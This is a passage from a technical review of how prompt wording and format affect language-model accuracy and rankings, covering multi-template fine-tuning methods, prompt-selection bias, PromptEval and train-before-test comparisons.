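Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested the small format changes that FormatSpread makes. They used LoRA to fine-tune eight models of up to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks in varied formats, then measured the spread over ten formats on new questions from those tasks. For comparison, they gave each model two solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

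Fine-tuning greatly raised accuracy but reliably reduced the spread in only one of the eight models. It increased the spread in another and made no clear difference in the other six. Calibration at test time reduced the spread in six of the eight.

This result does not necessarily contradict PAFT, because the two studies made different comparisons. Wei and colleagues compared training on many prompts with training on one, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues compared training on varied formats with putting two examples in the prompt, which itself reduces format sensitivity. Seleznyov and colleagues also had less variation to remove. With answers scored by probability, the average standard deviation across formats was between 1.5 and 4.5 points for their eight models, compared with 8.4 for Llama before fine-tuning in the PAFT experiments. Light training on varied formats may therefore add little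 to two good examples, but the result does not show whether it beats training on a single format.

Testing on formats that combined familiar parts in new ways barely changed the results. With training on general instruction data from another source instead, accuracy fell below that of the two-example prompt, which suggests that much of the earlier gain came from practice on the tasks themselves.

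### New prompts for new tasks

The most demanding test changes both the task and the prompt. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four base models on 48 datasets covering tasks such as question answering, sentiment and summarisation. They then tested the models on 11 datasets from kinds of task absent from training, such as deciding whether one text implies another or what a pronoun refers to. Each test dataset had 5 to 15 human-written prompt templates, which differed in wording, structure and the order of the options.

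They compared four ways of filling a batch, the group of training examples behind a single update to the model.

| Method | Contents of a batch |
|---|---|
| Single | Different questions, with one fixed template per dataset |
| All shuffled | A random mix of questions and templates |
| All in one batch | A few questions, each in every template |
| One at a time | Different questions in the same template, with a new template in the next batch |

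The main score was Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the model's answer and the reference share in the same order. A perfect match scores 1. The next table gives the average score over all templates, then the score with the worst template. PPCL and CoIN train on many templates with an extra objective.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
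| Single | 0.514, 0.308 | 0.634, 0.416 | 0.479, 0.210 | 0.639, 0.519 |
| All shuffled | 0.554, 0.406 | 0.668, 0.485 | 0.531, 0.310 | 0.642, 0.458 |
| All in one batch | 0.556, 0.452 | 0.655, 0.467 | 0.524, 0.379 | 0.648, 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.563, 0.449 | 0.653, 0.462 | 0.534, 0.363 | 0.645, 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.521, 0.368 | 0.659, 0.480 | 0.531, 0.316 | 0.649, 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529, 0.392 | 0.673, 0.480 | 0.511, 0.302 | 0.643, 0.530 |

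On Llama-3.2-1B, using one template per batch raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363. Extra updates don't explain the gain, because five passes over the single-template data reached only 0.242. But the best template scored 0.634, so the gap between the best and worst templates was still about half the model's average score.

Sadrieh and Štefánik report that the gap between the best and worst templates remains at 40–57% of performance across all training methods. When the gap is recalculated from their scores and averaged over the four models, single-template training is at the top of that range, and the methods with several templates leave 40–47%. Some of this gap is due to chance. On one test dataset, which has only 56 questions and 15 templates, the best template would beat the worst by more than 20 points on average even if the templates were equally good and their errors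 independent. Most of the other datasets are much larger, so chance can't account for the whole gap.

Llama-3.1-8B is the exception. Every multi-template method except CoIN lowered the model's worst-template score, from 0.519 to between 0.458 and 0.493. Sadrieh and Štefánik note that single-template training was already strong on this model and that most of the progress came in the first 1,000 steps. This would better explain why the score didn't improve than why it fell.

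The single template may also have been a lucky choice. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same four models, Sadrieh (2026) repeated single-template training with the first, second and third template of each dataset. On Qwen3-8B, average scores differed by 8.4 points between the first and third templates, and the best template varied by model.

The gains also depend on how answers are scored. When Sadrieh and Štefánik ranked the allowed answers by probability instead of using Rouge-L, training with one template per batch changed the gap between the best and worst templates by at most 1.3 points in any model, and widened it in both Llamas. Much of the improvement in Rouge-L may therefore come from writing answers in the form the template requires. They prefer Rouge-L because it captures this ability, and users need a written answer. The probability scores also detect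 differences poorly here, since they average 47–59% when guessing would give about 42%.

With four solved examples in the prompt and no training, the base Qwen3-8B averaged 0.660 and scored 0.469 with its worst template, better than after single-template training. The other three base models did much worse with examples than after any of the training methods.

### How much do the number and choice of templates matter?

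Sadrieh also tested the models on new questions from the training tasks, using templates from the training data. Training on several templates helped more on these questions than on new tasks, partly because the single-template models had never seen most of those templates. This also explains why tests on familiar tasks give more favorable results.

Training on more templates generally produced higher and steadier scores, with diminishing gains. The largest set averaged 6.3 templates per dataset. Picking one good template was no substitute for using many. Even in hindsight, the best template was the same for the thesis's two small models on only about 30% of datasets.

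The best way to arrange the batches is less certain. The thesis restricted most training runs to templates with the same expected answers. Shuffling everything gave a higher average than using one template per batch on three of the four models. Sadrieh and Štefánik recommend either arrangement.

### PPCL: penalising different answers

Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL) adds a penalty when a model responds differently to two versions of a question. Training puts the same question into two templates and computes the usual loss for each. It then averages the model's token probabilities over the positions in the correct answer, which gives one distribution per template, p and q. The full loss is

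loss = λ₁ CE(first version) + λ₂ CE(second version) + λ₃ JS(p, q)

CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss, which is low when the correct answer has a high probability. The λ values are weights, all set to 1 in these experiments. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 under one template and 0.5 under the other, with the rest going to "no". The two cross-entropies are 0.11 and 0.69, and the divergence is 0.10, so the total loss is 0.90. If the model gave "yes" the same probability under both templates, the divergence would be 0. With more than two templates, Sadrieh averages the divergence over every pair.

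PPCL worked as intended on familiar tasks, at least in the Llama models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the divergence at the start of the answer was 0.109 after single-template training and 0.024 with PPCL, the lowest of any method. On the new tasks, PPCL had the highest divergence (0.088) and single-template training had the lowest (0.070). But single-template training also had the lowest worst-template score, so low divergence does not guarantee good performance.

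Seleznyov and colleagues tried the same kind of penalty. In every model for which they report results, it led to lower accuracy and a higher spread than plain training on varied formats. But when Sadrieh and Štefánik scored by probability, PPCL had the highest accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, both on average and on the worst template.

### CoIN: pulling equivalent prompts together

Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN) acts on hidden states instead of answers. Each training group contains four prompts, each followed by its correct answer:

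- question 1 in template A, the reference point
- question 1 in template B, which should be close to it
- question 2 in template A, which should be far from it
- question 2 in template C, which should also be far from it

The two questions have different correct answers. Let h be the hidden state of the reference prompt at the last token of its answer, h⁺ the state for the same question in another template, and h⁻ a state for the other question. The extra loss is

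L = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) ÷ (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ)) ]

where sim is cosine similarity and the sum covers both prompts for question 2. The constant τ, 0.05 here, magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose h has a similarity of 0.8 to the matching prompt but 0.9 and 0.6 to the others. The loss is then 2.13. Raising the matching similarity to 0.95 cuts it to 0.31. Training minimises CE + λL, with a cap that stops the extra term from outweighing the ordinary loss.

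To check the effect, Sadrieh and Štefánik subtracted the similarity between different questions from the similarity between versions of the same question. On the new tasks, the difference at the end of the answer was between 0.74 and 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.063 with any other method. At the end of the prompt, before any answer, CoIN's advantage nearly disappeared. In Llama-3.2-1B, its difference there was 0.21, below the 0.26 from using one template per batch.

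One possible reason is that the matching prompts in a training group end with the same answer and the others end with a different one. A model can then lower the loss by encoding the answer it has just read, which doesn't help it produce one. Sadrieh moved the comparison to the last token of the prompt in the two small models, which raised the difference at that token to 0.61, but the average Rouge-L still fell by 0.4 points in one model and 4.4 in the other.

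Neither added objective reliably beat the simpler ways of mixing templates, although CoIN gave Qwen3-8B its highest average score and Llama-3.1-8B its highest worst-template score. The researchers took CoIN's settings from the original work without tuning them, so a better-tuned version might score higher.

### Do different templates pull the model in different directions?

Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the differences between batches to conflicting updates. Each update follows a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to every trainable weight. They computed a separate gradient for each template in the two Llama models. For 57% of the weights in the small model and 64% in the large one, the gradients of at least two templates had opposite directions. Averaging the gradients reduced their length by 18–20%. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, which are closest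 to the surface form of the prompt.

These percentages overstate the conflict between templates, because adding templates makes it likelier that at least two conflict on any given weight. Five unrelated gradients would conflict on 94% of weights. The templates' gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they pointed in broadly similar directions. The researchers don't report how often gradients from different questions in the same template conflict, which would show how much of the conflict comes from the templates.

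In three of the four models, putting all the templates in one batch gave slightly higher worst-template scores than using them one at a time. If conflict within a batch made models less robust, those scores should have been lower. Combining the templates usually lowered the best-template score, but that could also be because each batch contained fewer distinct questions. Using one template at a time doesn't remove the conflict either, since the opposing updates still follow one another.

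The thesis tests the idea more directly by removing the conflict. Its method, Prompt-TIES, first drops the smallest 20% of entries from each template's gradient. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total push and averages only the gradients in that direction. If three templates push a weight by +3, +2 and −2, the ordinary average is +1, but Prompt-TIES gives +2.5.

In the two small models, this and a similar method roughly halved how much scores on individual questions varied between templates, with little loss of accuracy. The worst template's overall score barely improved. The advantage disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter models, which used LoRA. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA's small matrices don't share a common set of coordinates, so comparing their signs entry by entry makes little sense.

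### The worst template changes from question to question

A method can make individual answers more consistent across templates without raising the worst template's accuracy, because often no single template is worst on every question. For example, if template A gets only question 1 right on a two-question test and template B gets only question 2 right, both score 50%. The spread between them is 0, even though whether each question is answered correctly depends on the template.

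Sadrieh measures this as

ρ = 1 − (spread between template averages) ÷ (average spread within a question)

In the example, ρ is 1 − 0/1 = 1. If the same template were always best and the same one always worst, ρ would be 0. Across models and test datasets, ρ averaged 54%, so more than half of the variation within questions is lost when template averages are compared. It was above 70% on two kinds of task and only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly everything. A high value may partly reflect guessing, since a model that doesn't know the answer can change its guess whenever the template changes.

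Answers that are consistent across templates can still be wrong. Prompt-TIES made the small Llama give the same answer under every template on four of six questions chosen because their answers varied most, but one of those four answers was wrong.

### Larger models

Model size can help more than training on many formats. Without extra training, GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of Liu and colleagues' test questions in all four forms, more than the 9-billion-parameter version did after training. The same training raised the larger model's share to 31.1%.

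On ten tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues found an average spread of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. On some tasks, the two larger models still varied by 8 to 10 points. They may be steadier because of their size or because their training data already contained many formats, but this comparison can't separate the two explanations. Training one large base model twice on the same questions, once in one format and once in many, would separate them.

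## Should models be compared on one prompt, many prompts or each model's best prompt?

When two models take a test with several prompts, which one ranks higher can depend on how the scores are combined. In this invented example, each model takes the same test with three prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 68 | 40 | 59.3 | 70 | 40 |
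| Model B | 64 | 63 | 62 | 63.0 | 64 | 62 |

Model A wins on the first prompt and on best score, while B wins on the mean and on the worst score. Which comparison is most useful depends on how the model will be used. A score on one prompt predicts results for people who use that prompt. The best score matters to a company that will try many prompts, pick one and build it into a product. The mean estimates what people get if they pick a prompt without testing it, assuming they are equally likely to pick any of the three. The worst score matters when users write their own prompts and a failure is costly.

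Even "typical performance" is ambiguous here. The median favours A by 68 to 63 because it is unaffected by how badly A did on the third prompt. A also beats B on two of the three prompts. The mean depends heavily on which prompts the tester includes. Without the third prompt, A would win on the mean too, by 69.0 to 63.5.

### Early evidence that prompts reorder models

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) was a large early test of how model rankings depend on the wording of an instruction. It covered 39 tasks, 20 models and about 6.5 million instances. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the instructions and the researchers removed the faulty versions by hand, which left about 200 per task. The other 14 tasks each had 7 to 12 paraphrases written by people.

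They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which compares many rankings at once. It is 1 if every prompt produces the same ranking of the models and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With hundreds of prompts, it nearly equals the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as finding a rhyme, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks from BIG-bench Hard.

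On the rhyming task, two real models resembled model A. Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first on best score, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all the paraphrases.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best score to people building a particular application and the mean to developers announcing a new model. For a platform that offers many tasks, they propose a combined score:

combined = best × (1 − (best − mean))

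In the invented example, this gives 0.70 × 0.893 = 0.625 for A and 0.64 × 0.99 = 0.634 for B, which puts B slightly ahead. But there is no particular reason to think the formula weighs peak performance against steadiness correctly, and a reader who sees only the result can't tell a strong but erratic model from a weaker, steady one.

The study probably overstates how much wording alone reorders models. Each score came from 100 questions, so its standard error could be as large as 5 points. On the BIG-bench tasks, an answer counted only if it matched the reference exactly, and Hua and colleagues later found that lenient scoring can make the rankings from different wordings agree much better. The most striking examples are also extreme cases. T0pp ranked first with one wording of a BIG-bench Hard task and ninth with another, but Mizrahi and colleagues chose that pair, from the more than 15,000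 pairs that 175 paraphrases form, because its rankings agreed least.

In the same year, *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to MMLU could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking of 11. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) cites this as an effect of neutral reformatting, but the changes went beyond that. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols, put every correct answer in the same position, or scored the answers by a different method. With every correct answer in position A, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 41.8% to 66.4%, which reflects a bias towards that option, not better knowledge.

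When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the answer options in three subjects, Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth, and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.56. But tau stayed above 0.9 when they removed the subject's name from the instruction or ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:". The paper describes its figures as rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but its published accuracies give 0.56 on the ordinary scale of −1 to 1.

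A model with a clear lead on a broad benchmark may keep it in any prompt format. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with all of them. Within a single subject, though, most models' scores varied by about 10 points on average across templates. Averaging over MMLU's 57 subjects cancels many of these changes, so the overall ranking can be more stable than the ranking on the one subject a user cares about.

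### Giving each model its best prompt

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. They started from Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a framework whose public leaderboards usually give every model the same prompt. They compared five methods:

- HELM's usual zero-shot prompt, without a request for reasoning
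- the same instruction in the template of DSPy, a program for building and improving prompts
- the DSPy template with a request to reason step by step
- BFRS, which collects questions the model answered correctly, tries random sets of them as examples, and keeps the set that does best on validation questions
- MIPROv2, which also tries new instructions and uses earlier results to decide which combination to try next

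The table gives average accuracy across the benchmarks. The "best" column takes the highest of each model's five averages.

| Model | HELM prompt | Step-by-step request | Best | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
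| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% | 12.6 |

The average gain was 6 points, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. But the ranking by seven-benchmark average is the same in the first and last columns of scores, so anyone who used only that ranking would have reached the same conclusion from either column.

Some of the changes on individual benchmarks are also too small to show which model is better. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini scored 77.1% and Claude 76.3% with HELM's prompt, but o3 Mini scored 78.4% and Claude 80.6% when each had its best prompt. With 1,000 questions and confidence intervals of 2 to 3 points on each score, either lead could be due to chance. The change is clearer on GSM8K, where GPT-4o trailed Gemini by 2.9 points with HELM's prompt and led it by 6.5 with the best prompts. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations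 from patient notes, o3 Mini led Claude by 13 points with HELM's prompt and trailed it by 0.6 with the best prompts. Claude's 0.6-point lead is too small to show that it is better, but the overall change is far too large to be chance.

Most of the gain came from asking models to reason step by step. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with DSPy's plain template, 66.2% with the step-by-step request and 66.3% with the two search methods. The searched prompts added more than 1,700 tokens to each question, compared with 164 for the step-by-step request.

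This helps explain why o3 Mini gained least. It is the only one of the six that the researchers classify as a reasoning model, so it needed the request less. HELM's prompt was the same for all six models but put them in unequal conditions, because o3 Mini could reason first while the others mostly answered at once.

o3 Mini can still be sensitive to prompts despite its small average gain. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, its accuracy rose from 57.6% to 66.6% when the same instruction appeared in DSPy's plain template.

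All six models are now old. Aali and colleagues also capped outputs at under 200 tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning and may explain why Claude never scored above 84% on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The gains from reasoning could be different with a higher limit.

### Estimating scores on a hundred prompts

Testing every model on many prompts takes a lot of computation. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 templates require 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the distribution of scores across templates from a small share of those answers.

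If a tester can collect only 200 answers on one task with 100 templates, each template gets two questions. Its raw accuracy can then only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the scores would vary widely even if all the templates were equally good.

PromptEval avoids this by learning from all the answers together. It borrows a model from educational testing, where psychologists use it to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here a prompt takes the place of the student:

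P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

θᵢ measures how well the language model does with prompt i, and βⱼ measures the difficulty of question j. If θ is 1, the model has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. In the basic version, every prompt has its own θ. Better versions predict θ from features of the prompt, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its text, so results from one prompt also help to estimate similar ones.

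The program chooses pairs of prompts and questions so that each prompt gets about the same number of questions, and each question appears with about the same number of prompts. After fitting the θ and β values to the answers, it estimates each prompt's score as

estimated score = (correct answers + sum of P(correct) for the unasked questions) ÷ number of questions

For example, if a model answers three of four sampled questions correctly with a given prompt, and its predicted probabilities of answering the other 96 correctly add up to 60, the prompt's estimated score is 63%. Sorting the estimates for all the prompts gives the distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues treat its median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an unskilled one might get.

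To measure the error, they sorted the true and estimated scores and averaged the gaps between them. Every version of PromptEval had a smaller average error than raw accuracies on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and the word tasks that Mizrahi and colleagues used. They report accurate estimates for 100 MMLU templates with the compute of two ordinary runs, or 2% of what a full evaluation would need. On single tasks, 200 answers usually gave a good estimate of the median score, but estimates of the best and worst scores were less reliable and needed more answers.

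The formula also assumes that if one prompt works better than another, it does so on every question. Sadrieh found that the worst template often changes from question to question, which breaks this assumption. The errors partly cancel when PromptEval averages over many questions, but its estimates are guaranteed to converge on the true distribution only if the formula is right.

PromptEval also provides no way to choose which prompts belong in the pool, which Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge is the main remaining difficulty. A hundred templates that differ only in punctuation would give a precise estimate of format sensitivity but would not show how the model handles a vague request from a hurried user.

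### The case for one fixed prompt

With a fixed prompt, anyone can repeat the test, and new models can be added to the leaderboard without retesting the older ones. According to Aali and colleagues, HELM's designers chose simple prompts for another reason, to encourage "generic language interfaces" and discourage dependence on "model-specific incantations". This is a good argument for testing public assistants with simple prompts, since a model that needs special wording is less useful to people who don't know it.

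But a fixed prompt can favour one model by accident. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's success on one model predicts little about its success on another, and Vera Zúñiga cites a later estimate that puts the agreement between models' prompt rankings at a Kendall's W of only 0.24. The standard prompt may also inflate models' scores in general. In a small test of four OpenAI models by Mizrahi and colleagues, the benchmark's original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. The original instructions may have been in the models' training data, or they may have been clearer than the machine-written paraphrases.

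Results from a fixed prompt can be reproduced only if the tester publishes the prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues note that the reports announcing LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini did not disclose the instruction templates behind their results.

Some leaderboards, such as MTEB, use one prompt per model but let each developer choose it. MTEB is a set of benchmarks for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and sorting. Many of these models now take an instruction along with the text. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six of them on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts each. When bge-large had its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Someone who chose the prompts for every model could put any of the six first by giving it its best prompts and the others their worst.

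The second result is an upper limit, since no developer controls a competitor's prompts on MTEB. But a company that runs all the models itself and publishes the comparison could produce such a result. Kostiuk and Evenvoldsen also found that most models' reported scores were above their median across prompts. They compare this to p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable one. This can happen without bad intent, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. The six models are small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the prompt.

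### Search effort and the winner's curse

Comparing models on their best prompts suits people who will tune a prompt before they use a model. It also suits testers who want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, since a poor prompt could hide the ability. But a model's best score depends partly on how much effort went into finding the prompt.

Suppose scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, which is typical of what Sclar and colleagues found across formats. The best of 10 random formats would then score about 6 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 10 points above it. Two developers with the same model could therefore report scores about 4 points apart because one tried 10 formats and the other tried 100. The gap would usually be smaller, because real scores often bunch near the top with a few very low ones.

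That calculation assumes the tester knows each format's true accuracy. When accuracy is estimated from a limited test, the highest score tends to be inflated by chance, an effect known as the winner's curse. If ten prompts were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, as on a 200-question test, the highest score would be almost 5 points too high on average, assuming independent errors. The inflation would be somewhat smaller if all ten prompts were tested on the same questions.

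Small tests are also unreliable for identifying the best prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 prompts on three small models, repeating the comparison on five random samples of GSM8K and MMLU questions. With 200 questions per sample, the prompt that ranked first most often did so in only one to three of the five samples. On GSM8K, the rankings for Phi-3-mini had an average Spearman correlation of 0.91 between samples, yet three different prompts came first. Choosing the wrong one of several nearly equal prompts lowers the score only slightly. Reporting the chosen prompt's score on the same questions used to select it is a larger problem.

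Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for variation between samples. They say that on GSM8K this consistently matches or beats choosing by the average alone, but it did worse in two of the nine comparisons. Across both benchmarks, it did better in six comparisons, worse in four and the same in eight, which is weak evidence that it helps.

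A simpler remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends. This keeps the choice of prompt from inflating the reported score, but the chosen prompt can still be poor if the first set is small. Aali and colleagues didn't use the test questions in their prompt searches, and for MMLU-Pro each search had only 35 validation questions. The prompt that MIPROv2 found for Llama 3.3 scored 56.5% on the test, 8 points below HELM's ordinary prompt. The "best" scores that Aali and colleagues report are also biased slightly upward, because they picked the best of the five methods using the test results.

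Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that testers should evaluate the whole prompt-search procedure. The useful measure is the expected score on new questions after running a search with a given budget and using the prompt it returns. Plotting that score against the budget would let testers compare two models at the same budget and see whether one needs much more tuning than the other.

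The SIREN method starts after a search has produced a shortlist of prompts. It repeatedly splits a fresh set of questions in two. For each split, it uses the prompts' scores on one part to set their weights, then uses those weights to average their scores on the other part. It averages the results over many splits to get the final estimate and uses a resampling method to calculate the confidence interval.

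In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the weights are proportional to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1, so even a bad prompt gets substantial weight. If the shortlist were model A's three prompts from the invented example, the weights would be about 37%, 36% and 27%. The result would be 61.1, close to the mean of 59.3 and far below the best score of 70. Giving high scores much more weight would bring it near 70. Zhang and colleagues say their estimate need not match the performance of the prompt the search returned, and with these settings it is closer to an average over the shortlist.

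### What a fair report should disclose

A report should publish every model's score on every prompt, so that readers can summarize the scores in the way that fits their use. If it has room for only a few numbers, the mean and a low percentile suit a general assistant, and the best prompt's score on questions that weren't used to choose it suits a tuned application. A comparison should use the same pool of prompts for every model or give each the same search budget.

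A report should show the prompts exactly as the models received them, including any system message, chat template and worked examples in their original order. It should also state the limit on reply length, whether each model could reason before answering, the scoring rule, and the share of replies that the scoring program couldn't read. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) recommends explicitly reporting scoring logic, reply readability and robustness to prompts. It found no reliable link between a model's size and the spread of its scores across five prompts, with correlations from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the benchmark, so readers can't assume that a larger model is less sensitive to the prompt.

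Evaluators who search for good prompts should report how many they tried for each model, how they searched and which questions they used to choose among them. Aali and colleagues warn that leaderboards without standard families of prompts, disclosed search budgets or summaries of results over several prompts could encourage developers to optimise prompts just to rise in the rankings.

Ranks need a margin of error too. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking all the models on each sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repairs, two entries tied for first at 79.2%. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered their score to 78.3%, and 13 of the 173 entries belonged to a leading group that the test couldn't reliably rank. The leaderboard's top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times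 by less than the 0.9-point correction. The margin of error covers only chance in which tasks the test includes. Each entry combines a model with software and prompts, so a new record may not mean that the model itself is better.

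## Does it make a comparison fairer to fine-tune every model first?

Even when testers give each model its best prompt, one model can score higher because its training included more practice on that type of question. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen propose giving every model the same training on the task before the test. Model rankings then become more consistent across benchmarks. But the scores measure how good a model can become with training, which isn't always what a user wants to know.

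### Practice without the test questions

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" for any training that draws on knowledge of the tasks in a benchmark, even if the model never sees the benchmark's own questions. For example, Qwen's developers put instruction data into pretraining, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating and compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers allowed everyone to do.

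They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. To see whether newer models had an advantage, they divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, roughly when developers began to report such practices. Models also differ in how much computation went into pretraining, so the researchers fitted this formula:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

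Here C is the pretraining computation, c is the point below which models do no better than chance, and r is chance accuracy. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same pretraining computation. The difference was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero, because fine-tuning improved the older models much more.

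They also created such a gap deliberately. They fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, and those copies scored 8.6 points higher than the rest on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned both groups, which cut the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

The question format can also create the gap. In cloze tests, which score the full text of each answer without showing the model the options, newer and older models differed by at most 1.2 points on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. When the same questions listed lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions reduced those gaps to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

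Fine-tuning can therefore remove an advantage that depends on the form of the question. But these figures are averages over two groups of models, so they don't show whether any single model became less sensitive to its prompt.

Newer models can still be an improvement, even given these results. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which had used a similar amount of computation in pretraining. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters, so it takes much less computation to run.

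### Train-before-test on 24 benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether fine-tuning every model first makes benchmarks agree more on how models rank. They compared this with testing models as released, which they call "direct evaluation" (a term unrelated to direct prompting).

The 61 models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families. They included base and instruction-tuned versions, none with more than 14 billion parameters. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, maths and medicine. The models wrote out their answers on only two benchmarks, GSM8K and NQ-Open (a set of factual questions). On the rest, the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the allowed answers.

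For each model and benchmark, they:

- trained the model with rank-8 LoRA for five epochs (passes through the data), on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training examples
- repeated the training with three learning rates
- kept the version that did best on separate validation questions
- tested that version on the test questions with a zero-shot prompt

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average Kendall's tau between model rankings on pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. The share of model pairs ranked in opposite orders on two benchmarks therefore fell from about 24% to 12%. Counting differences that could be due to chance as ties raised the average before fine-tuning to 0.58, but had little effect on the average after fine-tuning.

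Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau between NQ-Open, the biggest outlier, and the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Both exceptions involved Social IQA, whose agreement with CommonsenseQA fell from 0.72 to 0.59 and with MathQA from 0.74 to 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues also used principal component analysis to look for a common factor behind the scores. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that explains the most variance between models. This combination explained 70% of the variance before fine-tuning and 86% afterwards. Models with more pretraining computation scored higher on it.

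Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before any fine-tuning by how well they predicted text published in 2025. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78), which is good evidence that the later rankings reflect something already present in the base models. For instruction-tuned models, the average tau was only 0.51, which the researchers attribute to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

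### How much of the agreement comes from size?

The models in the study range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test will rank the largest above the smallest. Agreement is lower among models of similar size, as the table shows.

| Parameters | Average tau, as released | Average tau, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
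| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
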